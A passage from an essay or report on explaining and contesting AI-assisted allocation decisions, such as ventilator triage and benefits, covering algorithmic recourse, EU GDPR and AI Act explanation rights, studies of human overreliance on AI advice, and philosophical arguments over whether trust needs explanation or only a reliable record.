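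When everyone within reach of the old cut-off was told to aim for it, their effort barely raised their chance of acceptance. The people who got places the first time were still above that cut-off, and there were only enough places for them. Aiming higher worked better but took more effort. On income data from California, raising the limit on each person's effort (the total distance their facts move, on a standardised scale) from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who later succeeded from 9.6% to 51.4%. The average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61.

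No advice can create more places, so there is a limit on how many refused people can succeed:

highest possible success rate = places ÷ people refused

If 40 of 100 people get places, at most 40 of the 60 people refused (67%) could later gain one, and only if all 40 original recipients lost theirs. Jabbari counts success only among the people refused at first and leaves out those they displace. Ruth's success would therefore raise this measure, with nothing subtracted for Tom's loss.

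Advising only some people can reduce wasted effort. In one of Jabbari's simulations, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a chosen group, raised average effort by half but the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But somebody then has to choose who gets advice. On another dataset, the method advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and men's success rate rose about twice as much as women's. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that recourse under limited capacity becomes an allocation problem itself.

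Offering recourse can even hurt people who would have been accepted without it. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) shows that a decision-maker who can set a burdensome requirement may impose it on applicants just above the old cut-off as well as those below it.

These studies mostly assume that a higher score means a person has improved, but many allocation scores measure need, so raising one would mean becoming worse off. A family might gain housing points by living in a more crowded flat, and a patient might move up a sickest-first list by getting sicker, but no authority should recommend either.

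Advice can still be useful if the authority is honest about its limits. In its letter to Ruth, the authority could give her score and the lowest score among people who got a flat this time, and warn her that the cut-off will probably change. Like an explanation card, the letter would state the conditions under which the advice holds. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a more ambitious attempt to design advice that will get a person accepted within a set number of rounds. So far this is a simulation with invented candidates. A real authority that made such a promise might have to hold a place for everyone who met the target.

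### Contesting an error in a crisis

In the ward, B can't become younger, and D can't get rid of kidney disease by the evening. Benefit decisions can also depend on facts that people can't change. In Arunkumar V's public housing system, 86% of refusals with several reasons were based on such facts, including immigration status and a lifetime entry on a sex offender register. That figure counts every possible combination of facts once, so it isn't the rate among real applicants. An honest explanation in these cases would include the fact that nothing the person could change would help. The study didn't test whether models' explanations include this.

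People can still contest the decision. If a clerk typed B's blood oxygen as 78% when the monitor showed 87%, the daughter needs four things:

- the exact text that the hospital gave the model, since the error may be in that copy and not in B's medical record
- evidence of the correct reading, such as a printout from the monitor
- repeated runs of the ranking with each reading, to find out whether the error mattered
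- someone with the authority to change the decision before the ventilators are in use

The runs have to be repeated because the model's answers vary. If B gets a ventilator in 4 of 100 runs with the wrong reading and in 55 of 100 with the right one, the error clearly mattered. If the figures were 4 and 6, correcting the record would make little or no difference. The hospital should fix the number of runs in advance. If relatives could ask for reruns until they got the answer they wanted, a family that asked for 20 runs with nothing corrected would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one that favoured B.

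The error might also be in another patient's record. If E's notes left out an illness that will shorten E's life, the model could rank E too high, and B would lose a ventilator. The daughter can't find this error because she can't read E's notes, so someone independent has to check the records of everyone in the comparison. If a correction moves B up, the patient who moves down has the same interest in contesting the new ranking.

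A factual error is the easiest thing to contest. To argue that the hospital broke its own policy, the daughter would need to know the policy and have evidence of how the model treats other patients like B, which only an audit could provide. To argue that the policy itself is unfair, she would need a written rule to object to, and the language model in the ward doesn't have one.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Leonelli argues that post hoc explanations can't support this. Someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP chart is disputing a separate method's approximation of the model, and the organisation can reply that the model works differently.

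This is convincing when someone challenges the model's reasoning, but too strong when they challenge a fact it relied on. The daughter can show that the oxygen reading was wrong, and that the ranking changes when the hospital corrects it, without knowing how the model used the reading.

Leonelli's alternative resembles the design in which a language model extracts facts and a published rule determines the outcome. In Leonelli's version, the rule is a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts in which experts have recorded how likely each fact is, given the others. For a benefit claim, the network would always include the claimant's employment, income, residency and contribution record. The language model would propose values for these from the claimant's documents. If the values were inconsistent, the network would send a question back to the language model. Once they were consistent, it would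 calculate the result. A claimant could then dispute a single value or link in the diagram.

Leonelli describes the design but does not test it, and acknowledges that nobody has solved how to convert ordinary language into the network's fixed list of facts. Another language model would write up the result for the claimant, and it could leave out a reason, as Gemma-4-12B did with the family's home. The organisation would have to check the letter against the network's record.

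### Rights under the GDPR

Two European Union laws can give people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. The older one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions.

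The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The company that produced the score told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. Its information even suggested that her credit was good.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court linked this right to contesting decisions, because people can't properly challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

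Under the ruling, the Austrian court could also decide that it was enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations are practical because anyone who can run the system can produce them.

If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the organisation has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't let trade secrets override the right to an explanation in every case. This procedure would suit the ward, where a court or regulator could examine E's record without showing it to B's daughter.

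The GDPR might not cover the ward, because a clinician makes the final decision. In an earlier case about a German credit agency, the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. B's daughter could argue that the same applies if the clinician nearly always follows the model's ranking, but her argument is much weaker if the clinician examines the patients and often overrules the model.

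### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with help from AI. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first where both would apply.

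Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients, systems that set priorities for dispatching ambulances and other emergency services, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. A ventilator ranking would probably count as emergency triage. Article 86 doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

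It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the date as 2 August 2026, which is still the general date for the Act. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and for systems in Annex III those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't change Article 86. A refused applicant could argue that the right already applies because Annex III lists the system, while an authority could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

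The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that, although public authorities and their suppliers must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030. Someone refused by a fully automated system today therefore has a firmer claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

How much an explanation under Article 86 must contain is also unsettled. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that an explanation should meet the standard the Court set for the GDPR and let people recognise a breach of their rights, so that they can complain to a regulator. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this. This reading fits the purpose of the right, but the text of Article 86 mentions only the AI's role and the main elements of the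 decision, and doesn't require an account of how the system works.

### Whether current methods can meet these duties

A published score can meet most of these duties easily. A general language model can meet some of them.

| What the person may be entitled to | Published points score | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the system used (GDPR) | The list of inputs | The hospital can show what it submitted, but not reliably which parts affected the ranking |
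| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | The rule itself, in plain words | No current method can establish this reliably |
| How different data would have changed the result (a form of explanation a court may accept under the GDPR) | Simple arithmetic | Repeated runs with the facts changed |
| The AI's role in the decision (AI Act) | The hospital's own procedure | The hospital's own procedure |
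| The main elements of the decision (AI Act) | The points for each fact | The clinician's reasons, if she had her own |

The second duty is the hardest for a language model to meet because it requires a faithful explanation. The words "actually applied" rule out an account that only sounds right, so neither the model's two sentences about the ward nor an attribution chart would be enough alone.

Counterfactuals are the most promising way around this. The hospital could tell B's daughter that B would have come second if B had been 51, and could prove it with repeated runs. But the Court suggested this form of explanation for a credit score, and left the Austrian court to decide whether it was enough. A credit score has a short list of inputs, so a company can vary each one. With pages of notes, the hospital would have to choose which facts to vary, and it could miss one that mattered. The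 answer would also hold only for a comparison with the same four patients.

Whether the hospital can meet the last duty depends on how the clinician chose E and C. If she examined the patients and had her own reasons, she can explain them. If she just followed the ranking, the main elements of the decision are the model's reasons, which the hospital can't reliably give. A hospital could make this duty easier to meet by having the clinician write down her reasons before she sees the ranking.

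An explanation might meet these duties and still not give recourse. The housing family's explanation was concise, easy to understand and true, and an authority could reasonably say it gave a main element of the decision. If the purpose is to let people contest a refusal, courts and regulators should ask for every separate reason, or at least a warning that there are other reasons. For most rule systems, this would be a short addition.

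In an emergency, the biggest obstacle is time, and B's daughter has perhaps an hour. The GDPR normally gives an organisation up to a month to answer a request. The woman in the Austrian case won a final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her. The most useful protection for B would be a second person who checks all five records against the monitors and the notes before the clinician connects the ventilators, whether or not anybody complains.

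## How explanations change the judgement of their users

A second person who checks the ward's ranking can protect B only by noticing when the model is wrong. An explanation might expose a mistaken ranking or make it more convincing. Researchers study this by giving people advice that the researchers know is right or wrong, and recording when people follow it.

### Appropriate reliance and its two errors

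Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

How often someone agrees with a model doesn't show whether they accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. One clinician follows the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another rejects 20 of the right answers and follows all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 80% of the time, but the first is right about every patient and the second about only 60.

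Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 45 hard questions about benefit rules to 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Most of the caseworkers also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at anything from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, so they followed the worst chatbot too often and the perfect one not often enough. Their guesses about the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%.

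To separate the two errors, researchers can record each person's answer before showing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors who answered questions about skin disease. The doctors then saw a language model's answer, with the passages it cited, and could change their minds. Two rates describe what they did:

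adoption of right advice = times the doctor switched to the model's right answer ÷ times the doctor was wrong and the model right

resistance to wrong advice = times the doctor kept a right answer ÷ times the doctor was right and the model wrong

The doctors adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%). Ideally, both rates would be 100%. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but that figure doesn't show the 17 cases where they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. These were only 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 cases where this error was possible.

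Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer, so a hospital could use the rates for survival predictions or departures from written policy, but not for value judgements.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to act on a wrong output. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out.

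*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. These figures show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they don't predict how often a real product would mislead anyone, because the suggestions were simulated.

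### Early tests of charts and images

An explanation that lacks the information people need can't help them judge a model. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked online workers whether a model's output would rise if one of its inputs increased. Each group of 20 people practised on 15 questions and then answered 15 more. People with SHAP charts got 41% right and those with no explanation got 49%, so neither group did better than chance. People with LIME charts averaged 69%, because many, but not all, of them learned to use the charts.

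The researchers also trained a computer program to answer from the same charts. It reached nearly 100% accuracy with LIME but only 65% with SHAP, even after 1,000 examples. The SHAP users were therefore missing information, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would suggest, while some LIME users had the information but couldn't use it. People did better with SHAP on another task, detecting that someone had filled in missing ages in a model's training data with the average age. They got 67% right with SHAP and 48% with LIME. A chart that helps an engineer find bad data may therefore be useless to a clinician who wants to know what would happen if B were younger.

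Clinicians have also struggled to use explanations that did contain a warning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 US states written cases with AI predictions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with image explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. According to the University of Michigan, those explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had to recognise this as a reason to reject the advice.

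Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a test in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. With a map of the areas that influenced the model, accuracy was 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain.

### Eight kinds of Shapley chart

SHAP has many versions, so a poor result might come from choosing the wrong one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, which differ in what they substitute for a missing fact. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and risk in pregnancy.

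For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's or transaction's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four facts with the largest Shapley values, along with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout was the same for all eight versions.

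The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of the answers given without an explanation had strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean a share of about 61% with one. The table compares accuracy and confidence with the control condition, and clarity with the average explanation.

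| What replaces a missing fact | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| A random value from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from a real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value drawn separately from real cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
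| Values from an altered case with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed people's accuracy. People were more confident with all eight, although the increase was negligible for random values. The version with zeros did best on one standard test of faithfulness, but people found it the most confusing, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen a poor chart for its readers.

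The study doesn't rule out that the charts affect accuracy. For the version with the highest ratio, 1.19, the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 76% to 87%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the rise in confidence as a sign of automation bias. That is a reasonable worry, but they don't report how often people followed wrong scores, which would be direct evidence of it.

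Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The researchers released the measurements from the reviews, but the fraud records are private, so outsiders can't repeat the part of the study that uses them. The company has no obvious reason to want a finding that explanations don't improve decisions, so I don't read the result as advertising.

It is less certain that the finding applies to triage. Like the participants, a triage clinician may have a score, a few facts and little time. But most participants weren't professionals, and for each dataset, at most 38% said they knew the subject. They also judged each case separately, whereas a clinician compares patients and can check at the bedside when a chart indicates low oxygen. The result gives a hospital good reason to test its charts on its own staff, but not to assume the charts would fail.

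### Explanations from language models

A language model's reasons are easier to read than a chart. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats.

| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
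|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors. In the last column, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the list of five, but about as often as with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this accuracy, but not when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered, so it is still unclear whether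 the reasoning itself helped.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% of the time when it was wrong. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, they should have followed the diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong.

Explanations can improve average accuracy just by making people more willing to follow advice that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. How often they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

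Inexperienced users may be especially easy to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. These figures are descriptive and do not come from a planned statistical test.

In the skin-disease study, doctors were more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when they thought that at least one cited passage supported it. They adopted right advice 77% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they didn't. They resisted wrong advice in only 35% of cases (8 of 23) when they saw support, compared with 92% (23 of 25) when they didn't. A passage about the right disease can look like support without settling whether the model's answer is correct. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues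 didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so a doctor who already doubted her own answer might have been readier both to see support and to switch.

### Aids that reduced overreliance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability.

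In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the doctors' results, but the sources helped most when they contained useful information. Sources are likely to help when they let a reader discover an error, and to harm when they only make the answer look well researched.

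People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A hospital could therefore show clinicians where a model's reasons conflict, instead of prompting the model for a more coherent explanation. In the ward, the clinician could see the statement that B's age makes a good outcome unlikely beside a separate estimate that B has a 75% chance of survival.

Showing people less of an explanation can also help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show each person during a decision. On an income-prediction task, this selection significantly reduced overreliance compared with every other condition, including one that showed the full analysis.

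Workers can sometimes use a score well. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with social workers who decided which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Without the algorithm's risk score, they missed some high-scoring children who later suffered serious harm. Once they had the score, requiring them to defer to it slightly more would have brought no significant expected benefit. Their own judgement apparently added enough that a stricter rule was unnecessary.

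### Human review in a crisis

Time pressure can make wrong advice more harmful even if people don't accept it more often. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate and explanations. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

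distance from own estimate to final one ÷ (distance from own estimate to final one + distance from AI's estimate to final one)

If an expert's first answer is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

In about 7% of assessments, experts who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, in line with the AI's error. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but the experts' average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, and some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

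*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure could make people who were given AI-generated explanations significantly less likely to accept correct advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. Reading an explanation takes time, so the people who most need a quick way to check advice may be the least able to use explanations.

A countdown also poorly reproduces the conditions of a hospital in crisis. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases. Suppose 400 patients arrive after an earthquake and the model makes mistakes on 8% of them, or 32 patients, as in the earlier example with crush injuries. If a reviewer has time to examine 50 records properly, a random selection would contain about four of the mistakes. Selecting 50 patients with crush injuries, whom the model gets wrong 20% of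 the time, would capture about ten. If the reviewer instead glances at all 400 records, the hospital can claim that a human checked every decision, but it has little reason to expect that the reviewer caught the mistakes.

A reviewer who has spent months approving correct rankings may also be poorly prepared for the week when one in 12 is wrong. In an ordinary month, with a failure rate of 0.2%, the reviewer would see about 500 rankings for each mistake. Gosciak and colleagues found that the more often caseworkers had agreed with the chatbot, the more likely they were to agree again.

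### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the model. If she reads only its summary of B's record, she can't tell that it left out B's improved breathing. She needs to see the original notes, the monitors and, where possible, the patient. She also needs to know how often the model has been wrong about each type of patient, because the caseworkers couldn't work out their chatbot's accuracy from its answers. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a weak substitute, and Gosciak and colleagues caution that it might also reduce trust in correct advice.

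A user who records her own ranking before seeing the model's has something to compare it with. This isn't enough by itself, since the doctors in the skin-disease study answered first and still abandoned correct answers. It may also make the model's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when they came before doctors had formed a view. A hospital could reserve this step for decisions where following a wrong ranking would do the most harm.

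The reviewer must also be able to stop the decision. If she has to write a justification each time she overrules the model but can accept its ranking with one click, the hospital has made it easier to accept than to overrule. During a surge, the hospital would do better to give her fewer cases, chosen by risk, and enough time to examine them.

The hospital can test whether the review works by running drills with planted errors, such as a mistyped oxygen level or a ranking that breaks the written policy. It should mix these with correct rankings and measure how often staff accept right advice and resist wrong advice under the workload it expects in a crisis. A handful of errors would be too few for a precise estimate. With 48 chances to resist wrong advice, the doctors' rate of doing so could have been anywhere from 51% to 78%. About 150 planted errors, spread across the staff, would narrow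 the margin of error to roughly eight points either way.

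## Whether trust requires explanation or only a good record

Suppose a hospital's audits and drills all go well. The model rarely makes an identifiable mistake, and staff catch most of those it does make. The hospital could show B's daughter this record, but it couldn't tell her why the model ranked B last. Philosophers disagree about whether the hospital may use the model anyway.

### The argument from owed reasons

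The argument against using it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever refuses someone a scarce good owes that person reasons they could accept as relevant.
2. Those reasons must be the ones that actually produced the decision.
3. Nobody can reliably get those reasons from an opaque model.
4. So opaque models should not decide who gets a scarce good.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the duty to give reasons outweighs the good the model would do. If the model saved enough lives, someone could accept all three premises and still want the hospital to use it.

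### Reasons for a rule and reasons for a refusal

The best-known account of fair rationing in health care comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it in the 1990s. Reasonable people disagree about which patients should come first, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a procedure that people could accept even when they disliked the result. Their standard, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

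- Publicity: the organisation publishes its rationing decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

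The ward can offer an appeal, since it can correct a wrong fact and run the ranking again. It does much worse on publicity and relevance. It can publish the instruction it gave the model, but not what the model did with it. B's daughter might accept "C is more likely to benefit" as a relevant reason, even though it leaves B without a ventilator. She wouldn't accept "the notes mention a care home", and the hospital can't assure her that this wasn't the reason. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that people must be able to know and challenge how those in power govern them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

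Daniels and Sabin were mainly concerned with insurers' decisions about which treatments to cover, so they wanted reasons for general policies. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the individual's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most when people can't avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a hospital in a shortage.

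One of Vredenburgh's examples shows why a little evidence may not be enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information would not have known what to do with it.

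Vredenburgh concludes that people usually need the general rules, the reasons for those rules, and free help from an expert, rather than the motive behind each decision. For example, an Australian government algorithm spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to find those who had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest the resulting debts without knowing anything more about their own notices.

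This answer works for an algorithm with a simple method. For complex ones, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate the model with a simpler set of rules. This is the weakest step for a general language model, given the evidence on post hoc explanations. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation can rule out opaque procedures altogether when the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements. If it is distributing other benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough. A ventilator doesn't fit neatly into either group, because many people would call emergency care an entitlement, but nobody can guarantee it in a shortage.

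Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. They add that in some decisions nobody can set the criteria in advance, and insisting on such explanations would make the decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust can still require one in particular cases. Allocation decisions seem to be a partial exception. A hospital has to discover from data who is likely to survive, but it can decide beforehand whether to favour the patients with the most years left.

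Some decisions need no explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a traffic fine when a video shows the driver passing a red light. The loser of a lottery gets no reason why they lost and someone else won, yet many people think lotteries are fair. So a hospital doesn't always owe a patient a reason specific to them. It may be enough to give a good reason for how it chooses between patients.

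But a lottery also guarantees that no fact about the patients affected the result. When a model ranks patients, some facts about B do affect the result, and B's daughter can reasonably ask for assurance that those facts were relevant. The first premise is therefore more convincing if it claims only that the hospital owes her a reason for using the procedure and good evidence that the procedure doesn't depend on irrelevant facts. An audit can supply some of that evidence, but only for the facts that somebody thought to test.

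### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as possible because of a theory about how cancer returned, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

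In 2019, the philosopher Alex London used this history to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), London thinks it is a mistake to put explanation ahead of accuracy where doctors don't know the underlying causes, because patients will suffer from missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Critics have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge.

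Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the reliability view its most developed form. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a model that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation, but does need evidence of four kinds:

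- tests of the model against known solutions and real data
- checks that its results don't depend on some quirk of how its makers built it
- a history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

This requires more than a high test score. Durán and Jongsma also warn that a system's reliability can differ between hospitals, as happened with IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, in New York and Copenhagen. On their view, therefore, a record from one hospital in an ordinary year is weak support for using a model in another hospital during a crisis.

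The examples on this side of the debate mostly concern predictions and treatments, and the argument probably doesn't extend to value judgements. A trial can show that aspirin relieves pain, and giving one patient a tablet doesn't deprive another. But no trial can test a value judgement, so a model can rank patients reliably only if someone has already specified the right order.

Durán and Jongsma largely agree. They argue that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, but not in acting on it. In one example, a model detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups have the same prediction, and a better model wouldn't settle which is right. Durán and Jongsma say that no algorithm can yet convincingly make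 such trade-offs alone, so doctors and patients have to discuss them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this compelling but thought that the gap between justified belief and justified action still left reasons for fear.

The reliability view therefore gives good reason to trust a model that estimates B's chance of survival, but very little reason to trust one that sets how much B's remaining years should count. The ward's model does both in a single ranking, and nobody can separate the two parts.

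Buijsman raises a different problem, which applies even to predictions. On the reliability view, a procedure is fair if it reaches the right result often enough, just as a trial is fair if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. But the procedure includes the people who use the model. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55.5% accuracy on their own and 53.9% with help from a model that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters chose worse candidates with a model that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. So a hospital that relies on a good record needs one for its clinicians and the model working together, because even a very accurate model may not improve results for patients.

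### Justifying a decision without knowing its cause

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reject the second premise, which requires the reasons that actually produced the decision. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which shows that the act was right. A nurse might give B extra oxygen only to impress a visitor, but B's breathlessness would still justify it. Babic and colleagues think that explanation methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but can't. They argue that people can trust a model if it is reliable and someone can justify the way its use distributes benefits and harms. One of their two main cases is a model that allocates donated organs.

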